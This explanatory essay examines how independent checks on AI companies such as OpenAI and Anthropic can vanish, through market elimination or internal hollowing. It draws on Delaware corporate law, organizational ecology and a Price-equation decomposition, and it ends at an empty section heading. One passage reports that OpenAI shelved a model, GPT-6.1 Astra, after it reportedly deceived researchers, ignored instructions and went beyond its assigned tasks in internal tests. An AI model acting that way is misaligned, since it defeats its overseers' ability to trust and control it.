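# How checks on AI companies disappear: losing in the market or being hollowed out from within

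## What checked governance at an AI company is

Checked governance is a company structure in which a separate body can overrule the founders and investors on stated matters. Two leading AI developers have such a structure. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and a trust elects most of the directors of Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Both companies also raise billions of dollars from investors who want a return. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter call the people who hold this power "mission guardians", who choose their own successors and may overrule investors for the sake of a mission. Fried and Reiter know of only one other company where guardians had a mission so sharply at odds with profit, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

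Understanding how such a check can disappear requires some company law, nearly all of it from Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate.

### Boards, charters and votes

Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, a corporation's board of directors manages the business or directs the people who do. In practice the board picks the chief executive, monitors the company's performance, and can dismiss the chief executive if the company does badly. Shareholders own the company but do not run it. They elect the directors, who serve one-year terms unless the company has chosen to stagger them, as a Delaware court explained in *Roven v. Cotter*. Shareholders can also remove directors and sue them. A shareholder who dislikes a product launch cannot overrule it but can vote for different directors at the next meeting.

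Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act loyally and carefully on behalf of others. In an ordinary corporation, those others are the shareholders. Directors must pursue long-run value for them and may look after staff, customers or the public only as a means to that end, according to the case law summarized in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026). When control of the company is for sale, the duty narrows to getting the highest value reasonably available, which lawyers call the *Revlon* duty after a 1986 case.

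A company's charter, or certificate of incorporation, is the founding document it files with the state. It sets out the company's purpose, its classes of shares and the powers of each class. To change the charter under the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*, the board first proposes an amendment and the holders of a majority of the voting shares then approve it. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 242* likens the charter to a constitution and stresses that shareholders cannot start the amendment process themselves.

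The same statute gives minority shareholders some protection. If an amendment would harm the rights of one class of shares, that class gets its own vote and can block the change. If the charter requires a supermajority (well above half the votes) for some decision, only the same supermajority can remove that requirement. A checking body with its own class of shares is therefore hard to remove by ordinary amendment, unless the terms of its shares include a way around these protections.

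Share classes can also separate votes from money. Normally a share carries one vote and a claim on profits. But if a founder keeps 10 million shares with ten votes each and sells the public 90 million shares with one vote each, the founder has 10% of the claim on profits and about 53% of the votes (100 million out of 190 million). Charters can also create shares that carry only votes or only a claim on profits. Anthropic has issued both kinds.

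### What a public benefit corporation requires

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs). A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit written into the charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good.

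The public has no legal means of enforcing the requirement that directors balance competing interests. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and only if they hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At the $380 billion valuation of Anthropic's February 2026 funding round, 2% came to $7.6 billion, so listing has lowered the threshold to $2 million and allowed many more shareholders to sue.

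A plaintiff who clears that hurdle faces a higher one, because the directors win if they were informed and disinterested and some person of sound judgment would approve their decision. The law also doesn't set how much weight directors must give to profit. Fried and Reiter point out that a board could give it a third of the weight, or a fifth. By the same reasoning, a board could give it nine tenths.

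No Delaware court had offered guidance on the balancing when Fried and Reiter wrote, but one did in July 2026, in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*. MPower Financing, a PBC short of cash, had accepted financing that let two of its lenders raise their combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85% of the common stock. Other shareholders sued the committee of independent directors that had approved the deal. The court held that PBC directors have no *Revlon* duty to put the highest shareholder value above everything else, and it dismissed the case because the committee met the statute's easy test. It left open whether judges might review other PBC sales more strictly.

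The protection covers any informed and disinterested balance, so it is as useful to a board that wants to do what investors ask as to one that wants to turn down a rich but reckless buyer. Greco and Guarnera note that the plaintiffs in *Drakes Landing* complained only about the shareholders' money. Nobody in the case argued that the committee had neglected the public.

PBC status allows directors to put the public first but does very little to make them do so. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2023 announcement of the trust that the PBC form does not make directors accountable to anyone besides shareholders. Compelling them to put the public first requires either stricter wording in the charter, such as OpenAI's clause requiring directors to consider only the mission on safety and security matters, or control over who the directors are.

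### Three arrangements

**A nonprofit that controls a company.** OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. In 2019, to take $1 billion from Microsoft, its board moved the operating business into a for-profit subsidiary and kept control of it. Investors received a written warning that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". The nonprofit's directors choose their own successors, so investors cannot vote them out. In October 2025, a restructuring turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (PBC) and renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation. After the restructuring, the Foundation owned 26% of the company, Microsoft 27%, and other investors and staff 47%. A 26% stake would not normally bring control, but the Foundation has special rights to appoint all of the company's directors and remove any of them (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic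 Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company*). Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they are largely overseeing themselves.

The main power of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is to elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. It is a purpose trust, meaning that its trustees serve a stated purpose instead of particular beneficiaries. It has seats for five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic chose the first group. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that trustees serve one-year terms and pick their successors after consulting the company. The trust does not run the company or approve new models. In the charter that Fried and Reiter examined in early 2026, it had a right to five days' notice of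 certain major transactions but could not veto them. Its influence is therefore indirect, through directors who oversee the chief executive and owe the same duty to balance as any other PBC director. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent.

Under **founder control**, neither an outside body nor ordinary investors can overrule the founders on most matters. At Meta, the owner of Facebook, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes because his shares carry ten votes each, while the shares sold to the public carry one. The other current example is Anthropic. Since its stock market listing in November 2026, its seven co-founders have together held 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not pick, under the terms in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The trust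 checks the founders' control by picking the other directors.

Shares with unequal votes used to be fairly unusual. In 2025, 41% of American companies going public had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter cited in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Founder control can protect a mission from investors, but it doesn't help if the founders change their minds.

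### Why anyone wanted a check

Fried and Reiter find three beliefs behind the decision to install mission guardians:

- A company should be run partly for the benefit of society at large, beyond its investors, staff and suppliers.
- Directors whom investors appoint cannot be trusted to run it that way.
- Guardians who answer to nobody but themselves can represent society effectively, if they have the power to override investors.

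Anthropic argued for the first two in 2023 by pointing to externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over how it affects them, but the general public has no contract with an AI developer and cannot charge it for a national security risk or an economic upheaval. Laws might protect the public, but Anthropic thought the technology was moving too fast for them. Meanwhile, shareholders elect directors, can remove and sue them, and often pay them in shares, so the ordinary pressures on a board all favor the shareholders' financial interests.

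The third belief is much shakier. Fried and Reiter argue against it, describing guardians as "agents without principals". A company can reward directors for profit because it can measure profit. Nobody can measure benefit to humanity well enough to pay guardians for producing it, or to tell when they have gone wrong. The usual worry is that guardians will then do too little and give way whenever money is at stake. Fried and Reiter add that guardians might do too much, hurting investors and setting back their own mission. This is a warning about what can happen, and three companies are too few to show much about how often it does. Anthropic seems to have had doubts too, since it called the trust an experiment and gave shareholders a way to undo it.

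### Capital, staff and computing power

This kind of check is under strain from the start because a frontier developer (one working on the most capable models) depends on people who can take their business elsewhere.

AI companies depend on outsiders most clearly for money. OpenAI's directors soon concluded that donations would not pay for their plans, and Microsoft eventually committed up to $13 billion. Anthropic raised $30 billion in its February 2026 round alone. Investors who pay in stages can and do ask for changes before each new stage. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, reportedly made new funding for OpenAI conditional on ending the cap on investors' profits.

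The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of companies to shed social commitments under market pressure. In their account, takeovers create this pressure. A small shareholder in a public company knows that one vote will not decide anything, feels no responsibility for the outcome, and sells to a bidder who promises to make more money by dropping the commitments. Boards anticipate this and drop the commitments themselves before a bidder appears. The standard remedy is to take power away from shareholders, which is roughly what OpenAI and Anthropic did.

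*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that this was the wrong remedy for AI companies. It focuses on "superstakeholders", staff and suppliers who also hold a stake in the company's future profits. Experienced AI researchers are scarce and receive part of their pay in equity. The large technology companies that supply computing power have also invested. Both groups can get their way without a vote. Amazon and Google hold Anthropic shares with almost no voting rights, but this doesn't reduce the leverage they have from supplying computers that Anthropic needs.

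These groups have an exit threat, meaning a credible threat to leave that makes a legal power too damaging to use. The chapter's main example is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and pressure from staff and Microsoft brought him back within a week. One episode cannot show that drift is inevitable, and staff who joined for the mission could in principle use the same threat to defend it. Still, the people with the most bargaining power at these companies mostly gain when profits rise.

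Pressure also comes from competitors. Fried and Reiter expect companies without guardians to rush into any profitable business that a guarded company gives up for its mission. That could ruin the guarded company, or convince the people inside that they can no longer keep the check. If checks on AI companies disappear, will it be because the companies that have them lose in the market, or because those companies survive but the checks stop working?

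## Two ways a check can disappear, and how to tell them apart

In competitive elimination, a check disappears because the company that has it fails, shrinks, or is sold to a buyer who ends the check. In internal hollowing, the company survives but its check loses force. You can tell them apart by what remains afterwards. After elimination, the company is gone or no longer matters much in the market, even if its charter is intact. After hollowing, the company still has its customers and staff, but the people who were supposed to be able to overrule its founders and investors no longer can.

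"Force" here means the range of decisions the checking body could stop if it tried. This is hard to observe from outside. If a board has overruled nobody for ten years, managers may respect it too much to bring it a bad proposal, or they may have stopped asking for its approval. At Ben & Jerry's, the independent directors and the parent company, Unilever, settled their conflicts privately for about two decades, according to Fried and Reiter. Outsiders got a clear view of the directors' power only when a dispute became public in 2021.

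A sale counts as elimination only if the buyer ends the check. Ben & Jerry's directors, for example, got their power to overrule Unilever in 2000 as part of the deal in which Unilever bought the company.

### Bypass, amendment and capture

Hollowing takes three forms, and each leaves different evidence.

In a bypass, other people make or reverse decisions without the checking body, even though its rules and members are formally in place. In July 2021 the Ben & Jerry's directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that they would not renew the license of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. In 2022 Unilever gave that company what it needed to keep selling there permanently. The directors still had their seats and their contractual powers. To detect a bypass, an outsider needs to know who made each decision and when the checking body learned of it.

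Amendment means changing the legal rules that give the body its power. It is usually the easiest form to see because companies file their charters with the state, but some of the rules can be in private documents. Anthropic's trust agreement, for example, was not public when *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* appeared in 2025. An amendment counts as hollowing only if it weakens the body, and some amendments strengthen it.

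Capture means that the checking body comes to consist of, or depend on, the people it should be checking. This is the hardest form to prove, because a captured board and a sincerely persuaded board cast the same votes. The signs are indirect, and include who proposed the members, what they stand to gain, and whether they also serve on the body they check, as many directors of the OpenAI Foundation do. *Amoral Drift* surveys research on foundation-owned companies which suggests that some separation between the foundation's directors and the company's managers helps keep profit motives in check. Other studies in the survey found that such companies flourish when the foundation's directors see themselves as "virtual owners", so separation has disadvantages too.

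Capture may also go uncorrected because nobody with a right to sue has a reason to. Anthropic's lawyers say the company and its larger long-term stockholders can sue the trustees. *Amoral Drift* points out that stockholders might sue a disloyal trustee who harmed the company, but would presumably not sue a lax trustee who allowed something unsafe and profitable.

One episode can involve more than one form. When staff and Microsoft forced OpenAI's board to take back Sam Altman in 2023, they reversed a decision that formally belonged to the board, which is close to bypass. All but one of the original directors then left, which raises the separate question of whether their replacements were independent enough.

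### The same pressure can cause either event

In "competitive elimination", "competitive" means that a company loses its place in the market, for whatever reason. A company with checks can fail because its rivals have better products, or because of a fraud unrelated to its governance. Hollowing can also have a commercial or personal cause.

| | Market pressure | Another cause |
|---|---|---|
| The company goes, and its check with it | Unchecked rivals win its customers | A fraud or a founders' quarrel ruins it |
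| The check goes, and the company survives | Investors refuse to fund the company unless it drops the check | A chief executive resents the board and fills it with friends |

Hart and Zingales's account of amoral drift covers both rows of the market-pressure column. The check is eliminated if a bidder buys the company and drops its commitments, and hollowed out if the board drops them before a bidder does. Hart and Zingales think boards do this even when there is no credible bidder, because directors believe, often wrongly, that the law requires them to maximize share value. An observer would then see the board apparently change its mind without a rival or a bid to explain it.

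Market pressure may have contributed to the hollowing out of a check, and a company with a check may fail for other reasons. Misjudging the cause leads to the wrong remedy. Stricter charters and more independent trustees can help when a chief executive packs the board. But if investors will fund another company instead, a stricter charter may only cause the company to lose in the market rather than have its check hollowed out.

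### Are AI companies too rigid to change?

Sociologists have argued since the 1970s about whether organizations mostly adapt or mostly die and are replaced by different ones. The founders of organizational ecology, the branch of sociology that studies populations of organizations with ideas from population biology, firmly held that they mostly die and are replaced. *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology* (Singh and Lumsden, 1990) describes the classical position that organizations face strong inertial pressures once founded, and that populations therefore change largely through foundings and failures.

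Michael Hannan and John Freeman published the argument in 1977 and developed it in 1984. Modern societies favor organizations that perform reliably and can account for what they do. To do both, an organization must reproduce the same structure day after day, which makes that structure hard to change. Selection therefore favors rigid organizations, and they become more rigid as they get older and larger. Attempting radical change raises their risk of failing. Hannan and Freeman counted an organization's mission and its form of authority among the "core" features that are hardest to change.

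A check that lets trustees overrule investors for the sake of a mission involves both of those features. If Hannan and Freeman are right about AI companies, checks should rarely be hollowed out from within, and they should become scarce mainly because the companies that have them fail and new companies start without them.

Evidence from young technology companies supports half of this. Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006), in *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, studied Silicon Valley companies that were at most ten years old and had at least ten employees when they entered the sample. Interviewers asked founders and current chief executives what model they had in mind for employing people: how to select staff, how to control their work and what would make them stay. The model had changed in 49% of the companies. Of the 154 companies in the survival analysis, 28 failed by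 mid-2001, and a change of model roughly tripled the risk of failure. Bringing in an outsider as chief executive did not appreciably affect survival. The researchers allowed for revenue, venture funding and industry, but a company with hidden troubles might be more likely both to change its model and to fail, so the change may not explain all of the added risk.

These companies could change, and about half of them altered something basic within a decade, but doing so harmed them. *Labor pains*, an earlier paper by Baron, Hannan and Burton from the same research group, suggests how. It found that changing the employment model increased staff turnover, especially among the most senior employees, and that the turnover then hurt performance.

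Removing a check would probably be dangerous in the same way only if the staff regard the check as part of what they joined. Hannan and colleagues note that organizations regularly change their legal ownership and financial structure without damaging their identity. OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in 2023 because the board had used its power, which suggests that most of them cared more about Altman and the company's prospects than about the board's authority. Some felt otherwise, and Fried and Reiter note that the researchers who seemed most safety-minded eventually left to start ventures that could compete with OpenAI. Their departure resembles the loss of senior staff in *Labor pains*, but OpenAI survived it.

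Age may also matter, though the findings that Singh and Lumsden review are mixed. The closest parallel is a 1989 study of health maintenance organizations, American providers of prepaid medical care, many of which converted from nonprofit to for-profit status after a radical change in their environment. Older ones took longer to convert. OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary when it was a little over three years old and restructured again at about ten, which makes it young by the standards of this literature. But its size should make it slower to change, if Hannan and Freeman are right that large organizations are more rigid.

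The law can also make a check rigid, in a way that has little to do with routines or staff. OpenAI cannot easily discard its guardians because it began as a nonprofit, and Delaware and California still regulate it as one. Anthropic wrote its failsafe into the trust from the start. The rigidity of a check therefore depends partly on its designers, and the founders of an AI company can choose a flexible one.

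None of this justifies assuming that selection dominates, as it would among truly rigid organizations. OpenAI has changed its legal structure twice and survived both times. Selection may also have little effect if companies rewrite their checks faster than customers and investors move between companies. Holm (2014), in *The significance of structural transformation to productivity growth*, explains that selection on a characteristic works only if companies differ in it fairly steadily.

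### Splitting the change into two parts

There is a way to measure how much each route contributes. Give every company a constraint score between 0 and 1, where 0 means that nobody can overrule the founders and investors and 1 means that an independent body can stop any decision that bears on the mission. Multiply each company's score by its market share and add up the results. This gives the market-weighted average constraint, and the change in that average over any period splits exactly into two sums:

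> change in average = sum of (new share − old share) × old score + sum of new share × (new score − old score)

The selection term, which comes first, is the change that would have happened if every company had kept its check as it was and only the market shares had moved. The hollowing term is the rest: what companies did to their own checks, weighted by how big they have become. (If companies strengthen their checks, this term is positive.)

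This is the Price equation, which George Price published in the early 1970s to separate natural selection from everything else that changes a population. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank, 2012) derives it by subtracting the old average from the new one, then adding and subtracting the average that the new shares and old scores would give. Regrouping the terms gives the two sums. Economists have also applied the equation to companies. Andersen's *Population Thinking and Evolutionary Economic Analysis* calls these sums the selection effect and the innovation effect, where "innovation" covers any change inside a company, including imitation, learning and random drift. Hollowing is an innovation effect in this sense.

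The following numbers are invented. Company A has a strong check, B a moderate one and C none.

| Company | Old score | New score | Old share | New share | Selection | Hollowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.35 | +0.040 | −0.105 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.35 | −0.030 | −0.070 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole market | 0.48 | 0.315 | 1.00 | 1.00 | +0.010 | −0.175 |

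The average falls by 0.165. Selection raises it slightly, because the most constrained company gains customers from a less constrained one, so hollowing at A and B accounts for more than the whole fall.

Suppose instead that all three companies keep their original scores but market share shifts toward the less constrained ones, so that the shares of A, B and C become 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The average falls from 0.48 to 0.26. The hollowing term is zero because no score has changed, so the whole fall of 0.22 is due to selection. An observer who knew only that constraint had declined across the industry could not tell which of the two changes had happened.

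The hollowing term uses new shares because the effect of a weaker check depends on how large the company is by the end of the period. Frank and Godsoe (2020) make this point in general terms in *The generalized Price equation*. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan, in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, instead weight internal changes by old shares and put the remainder into a separate cross term. In the invented example, that gives −0.170 for hollowing and −0.005 for the cross term. The cross term hardly matters there, but it would matter a great deal if a company dropped its check and grew quickly as a result, because that growth would show up in the cross term.

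Critics have called the Price equation a tautology. Van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's remark that the secret of success is to score one more goal than your opponent. Frank agrees that it is a tautology in a narrow sense, since its two sides are the same quantity in different forms. He answers that such rewriting is often useful, as when statisticians split a variance into components. Both points have some force for checks on AI companies. The equation divides a decline exactly into two kinds of event, but it doesn't identify the cause. A selection term of −0.22 is equally consistent with customers leaving the checked companies because of their checks and with A and B having had a bad year.

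Andersen notes that the same split can be applied within a company, to its parts rather than to whole companies, which helps explain capture. Suppose five members of a seven-person board would stop a reckless launch. Two of the five retire, and their successors would let it through. No director has changed their mind, but the board no longer has a majority for stopping the launch. This counts as hollowing at the level of the company, but it happened entirely through selection among directors.

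### How far to trust the numbers

There is no agreed way to score constraint. A trust that elects four of seven directors might be scored 0.8 or 0.4. Some conclusions hold despite this. In the invented example, selection is positive on any scale where A scores higher than B, because A gained exactly the share that B lost. Hollowing is negative on any scale where both scores fall. The sizes of the two terms mean much less than their signs, and in less tidy cases even the signs could depend on the scale.

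The measure used for companies' shares may matter just as much, since revenue, users and computing power would each give AI companies different weights. Holm reviews economists' attempts to split productivity growth in a similar way and finds that results vary with how researchers measure a company's size and with the length of the period. In most of these studies, shifts between companies account for little of the growth. But Foster and colleagues attributed 85% of the growth in labor productivity in American manufacturing between 1977 and 1982 to such shifts when they measured size in hours worked. Holm argues that the usual method also understates selection because it leaves out shifts between industries. The productivity studies therefore give only a weak reason to expect hollowing to be the larger term, and governance may not behave like productivity.

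Productivity researchers can study thousands of companies or plants, but only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, and just two of the leading ones have a check of the kind discussed here. One successful product could therefore determine the whole selection term for a year. The method also suits short periods better than long ones, as Andersen stresses, because selection pressures change as an industry grows.

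An average may be the wrong measure. If the main danger comes from the least constrained leading developer, the relevant number in the invented example is C's score, which is 0 before and after, so nothing has been lost by that measure. Fried and Reiter raise a similar worry when they argue that guardians at one or two companies will do society little good while the rest of the industry has none. Frank and Godsoe show that the same two-step split, changing the shares first and then the scores, also works for measures other than averages.

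### Hard cases

In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of the three founders of Inflection AI, the start-up behind the chatbot Pi, along with most of its staff. It reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly to license Inflection's models. Inflection carried on under a new chief executive, selling AI to businesses, and remained a public benefit corporation. No outside body could overrule its founders, so the episode removed no check in the strict sense, but a company with such a check could lose its staff in the same way.

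That would be elimination, even though the charter and the trust or nonprofit would survive, because the company they governed would no longer do the work anybody wanted to control. Britain's competition regulator similarly put substance over form when it treated the Inflection hiring as a merger, which it then cleared.

The arithmetic gives this answer only if one follows companies. Suppose a company with a score of 0.8 and a tenth of the market loses its whole team and business to a rival with no check. If one follows the company, its share falls from 0.1 to zero, and selection is −0.08. If one follows the team, it still has a tenth of the market but now works at a company with a score of zero, and hollowing is −0.08. Frank states explicitly that the equation allows any assignment of descendants to ancestors, so the analyst has to choose one. Following the company makes more sense here,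 because a check binds a legal entity and no longer applies to people who leave it.

Such a move has different effects when it is carried out than when it is only threatened. In 2023, OpenAI's staff threatened to quit en masse and take jobs at Microsoft. If they had left, the board would have kept its authority, but over very little, as in an elimination. They stayed because the board gave way, and the company survived with a weaker check.

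**Dropping the check to raise money.** A company that gives up its check because investors demand it has hollowed it by amendment, under market pressure. This differs from elimination even if the company would otherwise have gone bankrupt and lost the check anyway, because the company survives and goes on building AI without it. The hollowing can also be partial, as in OpenAI's restructuring. The company's December 2024 plan promised the nonprofit a "significant" stake in a new public benefit corporation, and *Amoral Drift* expected the change to give the company wide latitude to weigh its mission against profit. But the nonprofit Foundation kept the right to appoint the directors. A score would have to reflect both the expected latitude and this remaining control.

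**New companies that never adopt a check.** These companies make the industry as a whole less constrained, even though no existing check disappears. Suppose that in the invented example a fourth company with no check takes 20% of the market from the other three, in proportion to their size, and no company's score changes. The average falls from 0.48 to 0.384. The two-part formula would count the entire fall as selection, because A and B have smaller shares than before. But A and B have not shrunk relative to C, and both still have their checks. Holm's version of the accounting adds separate terms for entry and exit. The entry term is the newcomer's share times the gap between its score and the old average, which is 0.2 × (0 − 0.48) = −0.096, the entire fall.

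Checks can also disappear because few new companies adopt them, and this may turn out to be an important route. Fried and Reiter predict that, after what happened at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, few companies will deliberately adopt guardians whom investors cannot remove. They add that only Ben & Jerry's and Anthropic chose their guardians deliberately, since OpenAI inherited its arrangement from its years as a nonprofit. The prediction fits Hannan and Freeman's account of how populations of organizations change, in which foundings matter as much as failures.

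**A company can loosen its safety policy without changing its charter.** AI companies publish policies on how they test models and when they would hold one back, and managers can usually revise them. A looser policy makes the company less cautious, but whether the check has also weakened depends on how the policy was revised. If managers revised it without telling a board that was entitled to decide, it was a bypass. If the board approved the revision because its members depended on the managers, it was capture. But if an independent board looked at the evidence and sincerely concluded that the old policy was too strict, the check worked, even though the company became less cautious. Scores should therefore measure who could have stopped a decision, and analysts should track separately how cautious the decisions are.

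Fried and Reiter argue that at two of the three companies that have had such guardians, the check was destroyed when the guardians used it. At Ben & Jerry's, the directors' announcement on Israel set off counterboycotts, divestment by several American states and years of litigation, and the ice cream ended up on sale in Israel indefinitely. At OpenAI, most of the directors who dismissed Altman lost their own seats. Both companies survived, so both cases count as hollowing out. The guardians' own decisions were the immediate cause, although commercial pressure did much of the damage afterwards.

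It is less clear when the loss took place. Fried and Reiter treat the OpenAI board's use of its power as what ruined it. But the board may have already lost that power, and the dismissal only exposed the loss, since the staff and Microsoft could already threaten to exit before the directors voted. If so, OpenAI's score should fall gradually in the years before November 2023, as the company took on the investors and employees who could later overrule its board.

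## Do constrained AI companies lose in the market?

The argument that constrained AI companies lose in the market has three premises: checks on founders and investors cost money, they cost more than they bring in through public trust, committed staff and customers, and competition shrinks or eliminates the companies that have them before anyone needs the checks. If all three are true, a stronger trust at Anthropic or a stronger foundation at OpenAI would only lead to another company building the most powerful models sooner.

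### Selection without intent

The economist Armen Alchian set out the general form of the argument in 1950, in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*. Economists of the time mostly assumed that companies maximize profit. Alchian replied that under uncertainty nobody can, because each choice has a range of possible outcomes and managers learn only afterwards which one they got. He argued that companies that make a profit survive and those that lose money disappear, whether the survivors were clever or lucky. In his example, thousands of travelers leave Chicago on roads picked at random, and only one road has gas stations. An economist could predict that soon only the travelers on that road would still be driving, without assuming that any of them knew where the gas was.

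On this view, if checks cost more than they bring in, the companies left after some years would be the ones without them. This would happen even if every founder were sincere, every trustee were brave, and no founder ever decided that the mission was too expensive. Alchian also expected managers to copy whatever visibly successful companies do, which would speed up the process.

His test is easier to pass than it sounds, because a company's profits only have to be positive, not as large as possible. A company with wide margins can spend some of its profit on its mission indefinitely, as some foundation-owned companies in other industries have done for decades. A company can also run at a loss for as long as its investors are willing to fund it.

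Let *m* be a company's profit margin without the check, *c* the cost of the check and *b* its benefit, all as shares of revenue. The company loses money only if *c* − *b* is greater than *m*. In that case its reserves last for

> reserves ÷ (annual revenue × (*c* − *b* − *m*)) years

A hypothetical company has revenue of $50 billion a year and a margin of 5%. A check with a net cost of 9% of revenue would turn that margin into a loss of 4% of revenue, or $2 billion a year. Reserves of $40 billion would cover that loss for 20 years.

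Rivals can shorten that time by cutting prices, which reduces *m*. They can also outgrow a company that never loses money. Suppose a checked and an unchecked company start out the same size, and the check slows growth from 40% a quarter to 35%. After two years the checked company is eleven times its original size, but its share of their combined sales has fallen from 50% to 43%. If the gap lasts five years, the share falls to 33%. The checked company passes Alchian's test throughout, but its influence over how the industry develops shrinks.

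### What caution has cost so far

The most public setback for a constrained company came from a customer, the Pentagon. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the Pentagon's head, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on February 26. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) reports that Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk on March 3. Three days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that President Trump had already said in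 February that he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

The courts have split. On September 25 a panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted 2–1 to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under a 2018 procurement law. The majority found "ample support" for the view that Claude posed a national-security risk in systems used by the Pentagon or its contractors. In August a federal district court, ruling on a parallel designation under a different law, had found that the government retaliated against Anthropic and violated its First Amendment rights.

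Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The panel's ruling still stood on November 20, but Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

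Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers may delay or forgo purchases or demand extra contractual protections. The company is directly acknowledging that a decision it made on principle may hurt its shareholders.

The trust probably had little to do with the decision, however. Hegseth made his demand to Amodei, who is a founder, and the trust does not run the company. A founder-controlled company without a trust could have refused in the same way. The dispute shows that refusing a powerful customer can hurt a company. That harm can be attributed to the trust's check on the company only if Amodei would otherwise have given in and directors chosen by the trust would have stopped him.

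OpenAI gave up some business in September 2026 when it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October as a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. In internal tests, the model reportedly failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

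The commercial damage was probably limited. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra only that month, followed by two more models, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. In the growth example, a company that stopped growing for two months while its rival kept growing at 40% a quarter would fall from 50% to 44% of their combined sales, then hold that share if both grew equally fast. OpenAI had other new models to sell, so it presumably lost less than that.

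Here too the connection to the check is weak. OpenAI's Foundation has a safety committee that can halt releases, but a company without one might also hold back a model that deceives its makers and exceeds its instructions, because businesses don't want to buy such a model. Caution costs shareholders money only when it goes beyond what customers would want anyway.

The check itself can also slow a company down. Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, a Fortune article on Fried and Reiter's paper, quotes Fried's warning that having to win over the trust or its directors can "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business. At present, the delay may be small. Anthropic's trust has no veto over models or deals. OpenAI's Foundation does have vetoes, but its board overlaps with the company's, so a second approval comes mostly from the people who gave the first. The same features that limit delay may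 also make these checks weak. Getting consent from a fully separate body that had to approve every major release would take longer.

Fried and Reiter expect unguarded rivals to take up the business that a guarded company abandons. The guarded company may then lose more than revenue, because some of its best engineers may leave to continue the project at a rival or in a start-up of their own, and the public still gets the product. This argument is weaker for a company far ahead of its rivals, which can delay something that nobody else could build for a year. In May 2026 Fried and Reiter thought that Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX/xAI and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek were catching up with OpenAI or might already have passed it.

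### What a check might bring in

The elimination argument holds only if these costs exceed the benefits, which are hard to measure. Customers may trust a company more if someone independent can stop it, and researchers who worry about AI may prefer to work there. Anthropic's founders appeal to something like this in their letter to prospective shareholders, calling the company "deeply values-driven" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). But the letter is meant to sell shares, so it is weak evidence that customers pay for those values.

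Avoiding disasters is a more concrete benefit. Anthropic tells investors that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. A company that cannot insure against such an incident has a financial reason to prevent it, so its shareholders should, up to a point, welcome directors who do so.

But Anthropic also warns about serious incidents involving any frontier AI, including those its own models did not cause. A cautious company therefore pays the whole cost of its caution, but its careless rivals share the benefit and their accidents can still hurt it. The market will tend to reward caution less than it is worth to society, which is the same externality Anthropic cited when it set up the trust.

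### Anthropic's results

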